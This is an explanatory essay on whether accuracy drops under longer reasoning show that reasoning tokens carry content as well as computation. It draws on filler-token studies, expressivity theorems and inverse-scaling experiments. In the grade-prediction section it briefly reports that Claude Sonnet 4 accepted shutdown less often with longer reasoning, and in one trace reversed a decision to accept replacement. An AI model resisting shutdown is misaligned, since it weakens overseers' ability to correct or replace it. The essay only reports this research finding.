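# Does falling accuracy under longer reasoning refute the view that reasoning tokens only add computation?

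## What reasoning tokens are and two accounts of why they help

Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a large language model generates between a question and its final answer. Models that generate them often answer better, especially on mathematics and other problems that take several steps. Some researchers think the written steps help because of the information they contain, while others think each additional token helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. On some tasks, accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer, which seems directly relevant to this disagreement.

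### How a model produces a token

A token is a unit of text, typically a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. One complete run of the network, from the input sequence to those probabilities, is a forward pass. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

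Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means appending. Reasoning and answer come out of the same loop. The text between the question and the answer is the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought.

Almost every leading language model is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token in the sequence, called the token's state at that layer. To compute a token's new state, the layer first applies attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from the previous layer's states for that token and all earlier ones. The weights are larger for states that match the token's current state in ways the network learned during training. A small network then transforms the result, and the next layer repeats the procedure. The model predicts the next token from the last token's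 state at the top layer.

Attention therefore lets a later token draw on whatever the network computed at earlier positions, including results that never appeared as text. Each position's state depends only on that position and the ones before it. This fits a finding in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) that meaningless extra tokens improved accuracy when placed between the question and the answer, but not when placed before the question. Within a forward pass, information also moves only upward through the layers, so a result that forms at layer 30 can reach layer 31 of a later position but not layer 5. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that generated text is the only route from late layers back to early ones.

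### What an extra token supplies

Any token between the question and the answer adds a position at which the network can compute. Levy and colleagues note that this adds a fixed amount of capacity, whatever the token is. A token the model generates can also record a result, which the next forward pass receives as input at the first layer.

Suppose a model with 40 layers is calculating 17 × 6 + 5 and gets the product, 102, at layer 30. If it writes "102", the next forward pass starts with 102 in its input and can use all 40 layers to add 5. If it writes a dot instead, 102 may still exist in the dot's state at layer 30. The answer position can access it through attention, but only from layer 31 on, so the addition has to fit into the last 10 layers. The dot itself is the same symbol whether the model got 102, 112 or no product at all.

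*Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference in terms of parallel and sequential computation. A model with L layers and K tokens before the answer performs K parallel operations in each layer and L sequential steps. Adding M dummy tokens raises the number of parallel operations per layer to K + M but leaves the number of sequential steps at L. If the model instead generates M meaningful tokens and takes each one back in as input, it computes the answer through roughly M × L sequential steps.

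*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that can run inside a model without passing through a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. Doubling the sequence length therefore adds only 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000. Even many dots allow almost no extra sequential work, whereas a written intermediate result lets a new chain begin where the old one stopped.

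Brauer and colleagues observed the contrast inside DeepSeek V3, a model with public weights, as it solved small systems of equations. They used a technique that translates the model's internal state at any layer into the token it most resembles. When 25 dots followed the question, the intermediate values appeared across the dots' positions, in the same order from lower to upper layers as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

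Levy and colleagues compare the written case to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. The comparison captures how results are fed back, but not the effect of extra positions. A row of dots on the board would not help such a person, whereas a transformer can compute something at every dot.

The sum is too easy to require written steps. In tests reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 47% of arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each without writing any steps. A model of that strength would very likely produce 107 immediately. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the written chain influences the answer more as tasks get harder. It has little influence on easy tasks, while on hard tasks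 a wrong step tends to carry through to the answer.

A token also need not mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. Levy and colleagues imagine a procedure that adds 10 to every intermediate number before writing it and subtracts 10 again on the next round. The numbers would look wrong to a reader, but the procedure would still work. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likewise concludes that the existence of intermediate values matters more than their form. So "content" is best taken broadly, as whatever information the choice of token carries for the model, whether or not it matches the English meaning.

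### Reasoning models and reasoning budgets

An influential early method used only prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question, such as a word problem about tennis balls with a step-by-step solution. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the highest accuracy recorded at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

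Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before they answer. They mostly use reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and generally doesn't score the text of the reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early and prominent example. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance kept improving as it spent more time reasoning.

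A reasoning budget is a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* describes a setting that lets a user set this limit for each request, but Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that contain it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model now determines how much reasoning to do, and the user can choose an effort level as a guide.

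Researchers who study reasoning length usually plot the share of correct answers against the number of reasoning tokens. The points may come from one model under several token budgets, from a model that experimenters force to continue after it would have stopped, or from many answers sorted by the length of their reasoning. Sorting risks confusing the effect of length with that of difficulty, since models tend to write more on harder questions.

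### The two accounts

According to the computation account, reasoning tokens affect the answer only by giving the model more processing before it answers. If so, a model that can use the extra positions should do just as well when the reasoning tokens are replaced with an equal number of meaningless ones.

On the content account, the text of the reasoning tokens affects the answer. If we change "102" to "112" in the example, the answer should shift towards 117, even though the number of tokens stays the same.

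Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, draw the same contrast between a "forward-pass-computation hypothesis" and a "semantic-trace hypothesis". They conclude from their experiments that neither explains everything in its pure form. Their computation hypothesis is weaker than the view that reasoning tokens only add computation, since it treats extra computation as the primary reason for the benefit but not the only one.

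"Computation" can also mean serial computation, and here the two accounts overlap. A transformer carries out long sequences of dependent steps by writing down a result and reading it back in, so this kind of computation works through the content of the tokens. A computation account that excludes content therefore has to rely on the parallel work that any token permits. The content account has no such problem, because its defenders can accept that tokens add computation and deny only that they do nothing else.

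### Early tests with dots and pauses

The obvious way to test the two accounts against each other is to keep the tokens but remove their content. Filler tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, carry no information about the problem. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models to output as many dots as there were characters in the equation for the problem, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

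Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extended the test to eight multiple-choice tasks and a model with 175 billion parameters. They sampled 100 reasoning traces for each question, then replaced them with strings of dots ranging from zero to the length of the longest trace. The dots did not raise accuracy, and accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, two sets of factual and science questions, perhaps because such strings were unlike the model's training data. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning. But most of that evidence comes from AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where real reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points. It raised accuracy by less than five points on each of the other tasks, and lowered it on one of them, so the dots had little benefit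 to reproduce there.

A model that has never learned to use a delay may not benefit from it. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained models with a pause token. They inserted pauses at a tenth of the positions in the training text of a one-billion-parameter model, then appended 10 or 50 pauses to each question during finetuning, the later stage of training on a particular task. The resulting model beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage, but on GSM8K accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only during finetuning produced smaller and less consistent gains, and plain periods again did not help an ordinary model. On GSM8K, ten pauses worked best, and with fifty the accuracy fell back to the baseline.

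Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether dots could let a model solve a task it would otherwise fail. They trained small transformers, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three short strings of digits in a list add up to zero in every digit, counting modulo 10. On lists of twelve, models reached 100% with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even with five times as many training steps. On a related puzzle about pairs, the best model scored 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written steps.

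In the solution that Pfau and colleagues describe, the model can use each dot to add one pair of entries and, one layer higher, to search the list for a third entry that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then only has to detect whether the search succeeded at any dot. Dots help here because the model can check all the pairs in parallel. They don't help in this way when each step needs the result of the previous one. A transformer with dots stays within the complexity class TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With enough written steps, it can solve problems beyond that class, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

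The skill was also hard to teach. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without them, and almost none of the models trained on both dots and written solutions did better when later steps in those solutions depended on earlier ones. Models did learn to use the dots when the written solutions broke the puzzle into independent pieces. The experiment shows that tokens without content can help a transformer, but not whether ordinary written reasoning ever helps in that way. Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they did not rule it out for larger ones. Greenblatt found that later models do benefit from it without any such training.

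## The argument from decline, and what a computation account predicts

Falling accuracy seems to offer a test of the computation account that needs no filler, because extra computation should help a model or at worst make no difference. The argument from decline runs as follows:

1. If reasoning tokens only add computation, accuracy rises or levels off as the reasoning gets longer.
2. On some tasks, accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer.
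3. So reasoning tokens do not only add computation, and what they say affects the answer.

This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have observed such declines, for example in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), but the papers that come closest to the argument draw a different conclusion. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses the declines against the "simplistic belief that more computation inherently leads to better reasoning outcomes". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, also treats them as a counterexample to this popular view. Both papers still equate longer reasoning with more computation, but they reject the idea that more computation always helps, and so take the decline as a reason to doubt premise 1. Wang and Reid reject the view that length alone explains the benefit of reasoning, but they rely on other evidence. They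 attribute the decline in ordinary samples mostly to harder attempts running longer.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) supplies a convenient way to state the first premise exactly. It measures a model's compute budget by the number of tokens in the reasoning trace and defines the marginal utility of more reasoning as

MU(t) = Acc(t + Δt) − Acc(t)

where Acc(t) is accuracy with a budget of t tokens and Δt is 500. On the computation account, according to premise 1, MU(t) is never negative. One well-established negative value on one task would then be enough to refute the account, provided that the extra length really caused the loss.

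The two premises are not enough to establish the second half of the conclusion. They imply at most that reasoning tokens do something besides adding computation. Extra tokens might, for instance, draw attention away from the question, whatever their content.

### Three claims about computation

Someone who credits the success of reasoning to computation may have any of these claims in mind:

- The expressivity claim: more tokens enlarge the range of problems that a transformer can solve.
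- The benefit claim: where reasoning raises accuracy, the added computation is the reason.
- The token-count claim: only the number of reasoning tokens matters, whether it raises accuracy or lowers it.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) comes close to the benefit claim when it suggests, based on earlier work, that room to compute may matter more for performance than the tokens' meaning. In its own experiments, removing all natural-language text from reasoning traces lowered accuracy by less than two points, and shuffling the lines made almost no difference. But the shortened traces still contained the tokens with the relevant information. The experiments show that a model can do without full sentences and a sensible order, which is compatible with the content account.

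*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports a result that fits the benefit claim better. Models trained on traces whose steps had nothing to do with the problem did about as well as models trained on correct traces. So the steps need not make sense to a reader, but the model may still have got information from them, since a network can learn to use tokens in ways that have little to do with their ordinary meaning.

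A decline has little bearing on the expressivity claim, because longer reasoning may expand the range of problems that transformers can solve even while a particular transformer gets worse at one of them. It also has little bearing on the benefit claim. Suppose accuracy follows an inverted U, rising from 60% at 500 tokens to 80% at 4,000 and then falling to 70% at 16,000. The benefit claim is about the rise from 60% to 80%, so anyone who holds it can accept any explanation for the later fall, including that further reasoning led the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

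The token-count claim is compatible with any curve of accuracy against length, as long as traces of the same length lead to the same accuracy. Refuting it requires a difference in accuracy at a fixed length, and Brauer and colleagues found one without using any meaningful text. They asked DeepSeek V3 to add a number to a fact it had to recall, such as the age at which Mozart died. Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet all raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. With scrambled versions of the counting and alphabet sequences, accuracy was about ten points below that.

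So the choice of tokens can matter even when none of them is about the problem. This is evidence against the literal token-count claim, but it is compatible with the computation account, because some sequences may be easier for a network to compute over than others. Wang and Reid also do not rule out accounts on which different sequences give the model different opportunities to compute.

So none of the three claims rules out a decline. Premise 1 requires the further assumption that having more computation available never makes a model do worse. The mathematical results on transformers may seem to support that assumption.

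### What the expressivity theorems prove

An expressivity theorem describes which problems a type of network can solve under some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved such theorems for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime to keep the numbers in the tasks finite.

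Their negative theorem covers networks that answer immediately. If we fix the number of layers and let the width grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, then beyond some size no such network solves every case. The proof assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of problems whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Their positive theorem covers networks that write out their steps. For any maximum length of expression, a network with five layers can evaluate every expression up to that length correctly. Each layer needs only five attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side, and the width doesn't depend on the length. Feng and colleagues proved this by specifying weights that make some heads copy an earlier item, others average several items, and the small networks between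 them multiply numbers or look up results.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it may write. Their central result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

where n is the length of the input. Whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve by generating t(n) tokens before it answers. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can recognize every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

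In the proof, each generated token records the state the Turing machine entered at one step, the symbols it wrote and the directions in which it moved. Later positions attend to these records to work out what is on the machine's tape. Replacing the tokens with dots would make the construction fail, so the theorem does not support a computation account that gives the tokens' content no role.

Other theorems do concern tokens without content. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) studied transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. With a polynomial number of pause tokens, such transformers can solve every problem in AC⁰, the class of problems for fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, but without pauses they can solve only some of them. In the construction, each pause token represents a gate or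 a wire of the circuit. The positional encodings also specify how the gates connect, and two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. If precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, transformers with pauses can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, but London and Kanade could not prove that the pauses are necessary.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC⁰ by a different method. They treat padding as a chain of thought in which every token is the same blank symbol. With nᵏ blanks, a transformer has one position for each assignment of k variables to places in the input, so it can check all the assignments in parallel. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold for many variants of the model, and that numerical precision and depth are the main factors that change what padded transformers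 can compute.

All the positive results have the same logical form: for a given problem, there exists a set of weights with which a transformer solves it by using the extra tokens. Premise 1 is about a model that already has its weights. If we write W for a possible set of weights and W₀ for the set that training produced, the two statements are

there is a W such that W solves the problem with t tokens

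Acc(W₀, t + Δt) ≥ Acc(W₀, t) for every t

and the second does not follow from the first. In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal themselves caution that their positive results don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well.

London and Kanade's experiments show how wide the gap can be. They trained small two-layer transformers to compute parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. When the only training signal was the correct answer, no version, with or without pauses, did better than chance at any string length. The networks with pauses learned the task once they also received hints, which told the network at the jth pause whether the string contained at least j ones. Suitable weights therefore existed, but training on answers alone had not found them. Transformers without pauses received a different kind of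 hint, suited to step-by-step computation, and their accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits.

Models learn more easily from written steps. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers that solved their tasks almost perfectly, but each training set held a million examples with correct steps. Networks trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on slightly longer ones, with 16 to 18, but the paper offers no theory of how far this generalization extends. The theorems don't establish what happens when a model reasons for many times longer than the problem requires.

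### Free disposal

In economics, free disposal is the assumption that a firm can throw away surplus inputs at no cost, so more input never reduces its output. Premise 1 relies on the same assumption about tokens. If a model can ignore extra tokens and answer as it would have without them, adding tokens can't lower its accuracy.

The assumption is reasonable for networks that a mathematician designs. The designer can have such a network copy its answer to every later position, so the extra tokens do no harm. Similarly, an anytime algorithm keeps the best result it has found so far, so a longer run never returns a worse one. A language model has no such safeguard unless it happens to learn one. It generates its answer from the whole sequence, so if it reaches a correct result at token 800, the next 8,000 tokens can still change its answer.

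In some cases a trained model comes close to ignoring its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short at various points and asked for the answer. On three sets of science questions, the model gave a different answer than it did after the full trace less than 10% of the time. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation for a text, the model in the same study scored 71% when it answered directly and only 66% when it reasoned first. Whatever caused the drop, the model did not simply ignore its reasoning and keep the accuracy it had when answering directly.

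Attention gives one reason to expect longer reasoning to reduce accuracy. The weights that a position assigns to itself and all earlier positions add up to 1, so every extra token leaves less weight for the others unless its own weight is close to zero. If each of 100 question tokens gets 20 times the weight of each reasoning token, the question receives 2,000/3,000 of the weight, or 67%, when there are 1,000 reasoning tokens. With 10,000, it receives 2,000/12,000, or 17%. A network can compensate by giving the question tokens relatively more weight as the sequence grows, but only if it has learned to do so.

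Giving the question a smaller share of attention doesn't always reduce accuracy. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues measured the share of attention at the answer position that went to the question. At layer 40 it was 15.8% without filler and 3–4% with filler, yet accuracy rose with filler. The filler positions had attended to the question, and the answer position got the information from them instead. So the arithmetic of attention shows only that free disposal could fail, and finding out whether it does requires measuring accuracy.

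The most direct evidence comes from filler tokens, which have no content. Brauer and colleagues found that the gain from filler grows with length, levels off, and begins to shrink at very long lengths. Goyal and colleagues got a gain from pauses on math problems, but it likewise disappeared when they added too many. Filler is as close as a token can get to only adding computation, and past some length it too can lower accuracy. Premise 1 is therefore false in general. It may still hold for a particular model over a particular range of lengths, but anyone who uses the argument has to show that it does.

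### Which assumption is at fault

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this kind of situation in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows only from a group of assumptions, so when it fails, the physicist learns that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. One of his examples was Léon Foucault's finding in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The theory that light consists of particles had predicted the opposite, and many physicists considered it refuted. Duhem replied that the measurement contradicted a whole system of propositions, including assumptions about how particles of light interact with matter, and that someone might have built a different particle theory that agreed with the measurement.

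With the computation account as C and a decline as D, the argument assumes

C → not D

but what actually holds is closer to

(C and A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → not D

Here A₁ is free disposal. A₂ is the assumption that training gave the model enough practice with reasoning of the relevant length and format. A₃ is the assumption that the curve shows the effect of length, and not just that harder cases run longer. If accuracy declines, at least one of C, A₁, A₂ and A₃ is false, but it need not be C.

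This doesn't let a defender of the computation account explain away every result, because each way of saving the account has consequences that researchers can check. If the defender gives up free disposal and argues that extra tokens hurt merely by being there, filler of the same length should lower accuracy by a similar amount. If filler leaves accuracy unchanged on a task where written reasoning lowers it, that defence fails for that task. A defender who blames a lack of practice should expect the decline to shrink after training on longer traces. Still, the results with filler and pauses give independent reasons to doubt free disposal, so a defender who gives it up first isn't just making an excuse.

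### How much a decline should count

A decline that does not refute the computation account can still be evidence against it. One way to measure the strength of evidence is to ask how much more probable it is on one account than on the other. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | content account) / P(evidence | computation account)

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that someone starts with even odds between the two accounts. They give a decline on at least some tasks a probability of 0.9 if the content account is true, since reasoning text can mislead as well as help, and 0.6 if the computation account is true, since adding tokens might itself lower accuracy. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so observing a decline raises the probability of the content account from 50% to 60%.

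The figure of 0.6 mostly reflects doubts about free disposal. Someone who thought free disposal had a 40% chance of being true, and expected a decline somewhere if it was false, would arrive at 0.6. Someone 90% sure of free disposal would put the probability at 0.1, and the same decline would make them 90% confident in the content account. Much of the disagreement about the argument may therefore stem from how readily people assume that a model can ignore what it doesn't need.

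The kind of mistake a model makes can be much more informative than the decline in accuracy alone. For example, a word problem might ask how long a train journey takes and also mention the ticket price. As the reasoning gets longer, the model might give scattered wrong answers, or it might increasingly use the price in its calculation. Mistakes of the second kind are directed errors, meaning that they move toward a particular distractor or feature. We should expect them if the model keeps writing about the price and then acts on what it wrote.

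If a decline with mostly directed errors has a probability of 0.7 on the content account and 0.1 on the computation account, the likelihood ratio is 7, and even odds become a probability of 7/8, or about 88%, for the content account. The probability on the computation account isn't zero because the price is also in the question, and a model could give it more and more influence through internal processing without writing it down. Multiplying the two updates together would count the decline twice.

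With the same numbers, a decline with scattered errors would favour the computation account. Such a decline has a probability of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 if the content account is true and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if the computation account is true, so observing it would lower the probability of the content account from 50% to about 29%. Two experiments could therefore find equally steep declines but support opposite conclusions.

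### Predictions of the rival explanations

On the content account, accuracy declines because longer reasoning brings in misleading material and the answer follows it. Four other explanations are possible. In noise accumulation, any step can go wrong, so the chance of error grows with the number of steps. In context dilution, the model attends less to the question as more tokens compete for its attention. In training mismatch, the model loses accuracy because it is working at lengths or in formats it rarely met in training. In a selection effect, harder or more confusing cases run longer, so average accuracy falls with length even if the extra reasoning made no answer worse.

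Context dilution and training mismatch fit the computation account best, since neither requires the answer to depend on the content of the tokens. Noise accumulation is harder to classify. If an error in a written step spreads because the model reads it back in, the content of the trace is causing the decline, even though nothing in particular led the model to make that error. If the decline is a selection effect, length has no effect on accuracy that needs explaining.

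To separate the explanations, researchers can replace the reasoning with filler, or change its text while keeping its length fixed. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes doing both, by comparing a model's direct answer to a question with its answers to the same question after four kinds of trace: the model's own, a correct one supplied by the experimenter, a slightly corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. The predictions below assume each explanation acts alone, though several may well operate at once.

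| Explanation | Shape of the curve | Direction of errors | Filler tokens of the same length | Content swaps at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Falls once misleading material enters the trace, which may be early or late | Toward the distractor or feature that the trace discusses | No decline | Answers follow the new text; correct text restores accuracy |
| Noise accumulation | Often an inverted U: steps help while they simplify the problem, then each one mainly adds risk | Scattered | No decline, since filler has no written steps that can go wrong | Correct steps restore accuracy; corrupted steps lower it |
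| Context dilution | Gradual fall as the sequence grows, possibly after an early gain | Mostly scattered, with details of the question missing | A similar decline | Little change, unless the new text repeats the question |
| Training mismatch | Level or rising at familiar lengths, falling beyond them | Mostly scattered, with repetition and unfinished answers | A decline, perhaps a larger one, that shrinks after training with filler | Little change if the new text resembles the training data; a loss if it looks unusual |
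| Selection effect | Falls when researchers sort answers by length; no fall when they assign lengths at random | Whatever errors hard cases usually produce | No decline, since the experimenter sets the length | No prediction, since the explanation concerns which cases run long |

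## Experiments where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models usually do at least as well on standard benchmarks when they reason for longer, so researchers need unusual tasks to study declines. Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed several such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and tested nine models on them: three Claude models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI's o-series, and three with public weights (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B). They found clear declines, but many accuracy curves were flat, noisy or rising. The kinds of mistakes also differed between tasks, and some tended toward particular wrong answers.

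### Three ways to vary the length

In the controlled setup, Gema and colleagues gave the model a budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 16,384 reasoning tokens, with an instruction in capital letters to use all of them and a keyword ranging from "think" to "ultrathink". For a budget of zero, they turned reasoning off, except in OpenAI's models, which offer only low, medium and high effort. The models wrote more when the budget was larger, though not in proportion. Every question appears at every budget, so the larger budgets don't have a greater share of hard questions. However, the instruction to use every token changes more than the length of the reasoning. A model told to "ultrathink" about a simple question involving two pieces of fruit may look for a complication that it would otherwise have ignored.

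In the natural setup, the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning length. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy of each rank across all questions. Each rank therefore covers the same questions, but a selection effect is still possible, since a model that gets confused on one attempt may write more and also answer wrongly.

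In the cautioned setup, the model gets a budget but is told it doesn't need to use all of it. If accuracy fell only because models had to fill the budget, the decline should disappear in this setup.

### Counting with distractors

In the simplest task, the model has to count the things a user has, and the answer is always 2. In one question from Gema and colleagues, the model has to calculate how many fruits the user has. The user has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The full set contains 2,500 questions, each with one to five numerical distractors.

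Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, in both the controlled and the natural setup. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy in the natural setup fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, but it showed no such fall in the controlled setup. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces. The Claude models also declined in the cautioned setup, so the instruction to use every token can't fully explain their decline.

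One of the published traces shows how such a mistake can develop. The user has a board game and a video game. The distractors include a 13% probability that the games are imported, a friend's opinion that there are probably no more than 38 games, and another opinion that the number is probably even. Without reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, its reasoning included more than once the possibility that the question might just be about two games, but each time it returned to the percentages. It answered 26, because 13 × 2 is 26, which is even and less than 38. Gema and colleagues saw the same sequence in other traces, in both the controlled and the natural setup, where the reasoning moves from the distractors to the simple answer and back to the distractors.

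Distractors in the form of Python code had a similar effect on Opus 4, whose accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. o3's accuracy was lower overall but rose with longer reasoning. When the inserted text was about cognitive biases, the philosophy of perception or flattery by language models, accuracy never fell by more than about two points at any length. One of these texts even mentioned a wrong total, 4, as the number that 90% of models agree on. Irrelevant text and longer reasoning were therefore not enough to cause a large decline, and the distractors that did cause harm looked like material for a calculation or a program.

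Resemblance to a familiar puzzle can have a similar effect. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 questions that resemble famous paradoxes but have trivial answers. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate with longer reasoning in the controlled setup. Their traces typically begin with the resemblance to a paradox, followed by attempts to apply its solution.

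On these questions, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so the models paid attention to the actual question. If irrelevant text always did harm by competing for attention, accuracy should have fallen instead. But this comparison varies the question, not the length of the reasoning. The explanation is also less certain for o3 than for the other two models, because OpenAI doesn't reveal o3's full reasoning traces.

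### Predicting grades

The next task uses survey data about real students. The model predicts a student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as their stress level and their hours of study, sleep and exercise. Study hours correlate with the true grades at 0.73, far more than any other feature. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mostly on study hours. With larger reasoning budgets, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate.

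For example, one student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9, and got a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The longest trace discusses exhaustion from exercise and lack of sleep at length. The correlations show that such cases were part of a wider pattern across the 500 students in the test. They are also more informative than the average error, which can rise for unrelated reasons, such as DeepSeek R1 sometimes giving a student's ID number as the grade.

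When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini. Opus 4's predictions then followed study hours at every reasoning budget, and its traces show it looking for the most similar student among the examples.

Gema and colleagues also built a version in which the examples could mislead. Students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the test student's own group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another group. Neither figure changed noticeably as reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens. Because predictions could stay accurate over long traces, context dilution and training mismatch are less plausible explanations of the decline without examples. They remain possible, because copying from a similar student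 is an easier task and may be less sensitive to length. The steady error with examples from another group also shows that longer reasoning doesn't always make a misleading pattern in the prompt more harmful.

Longer reasoning also shifted one model's answers in a consistent direction on a question that has no correct answer. When asked whether it would mind being turned off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most. In one trace, it decides to accept being replaced, then changes its answer after reflecting further. R1's answers hardly changed, and o3 became slightly more accepting. On most of the other 14 tests of safety-related attitudes, the results were flat or noisy as reasoning got longer.

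### Logic puzzles

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to match people with attributes such as their hobby, sport and favourite flower. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. In the natural setup, all nine models became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. In the controlled setup, the Claude models and o3-mini generally improved with larger budgets, although the accuracy of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 dipped at intermediate budgets.

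The contrast suggests that long attempts are often long because something has gone wrong. If the extra tokens themselves lowered accuracy, asking for more of them should have lowered it too. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that explicit budgets may keep models from exploring without direction.

In a comparison of the shortest and longest traces, the short ones worked through the clues systematically, while the long ones tried many arrangements and kept questioning earlier deductions. On one 8 × 8 puzzle, the shortest attempt took 6,205 tokens and correctly put the Tennessee Titans supporter in position 8. The longest took 21,774 tokens and gave position 5. It considered the correct arrangement, with the squash player in position 6 and the fishing enthusiast in position 7, but rejected it because position 6 already had a hobby and position 7 already had a sport. There was no conflict,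 since squash is a sport and fishing is a hobby. It also questioned a link between ice hockey and the Philadelphia Eagles that followed directly from two of the clues.

### How widespread the declines are

Whether accuracy rose or fell with longer reasoning varied with the task, the model and the setup. Gema and colleagues counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeded two points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

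| Task | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Claude models fall; o3-mini and o3 stay near perfect; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B rise, then level off | Claude models, o4-mini and all three open models fall; o3-mini and o3 stay near perfect |
| Counting, code distractors | Claude models fall; OpenAI models rise; R1 and QwQ-32B are flat | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; most others are flat or noisy |
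| Grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 get worse; Qwen3-32B improves; the rest are noisy | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini get worse; most others are flat or noisy |
| Grades, with examples | All flat except o3-mini, which gets worse | All flat except o3-mini, which gets worse |
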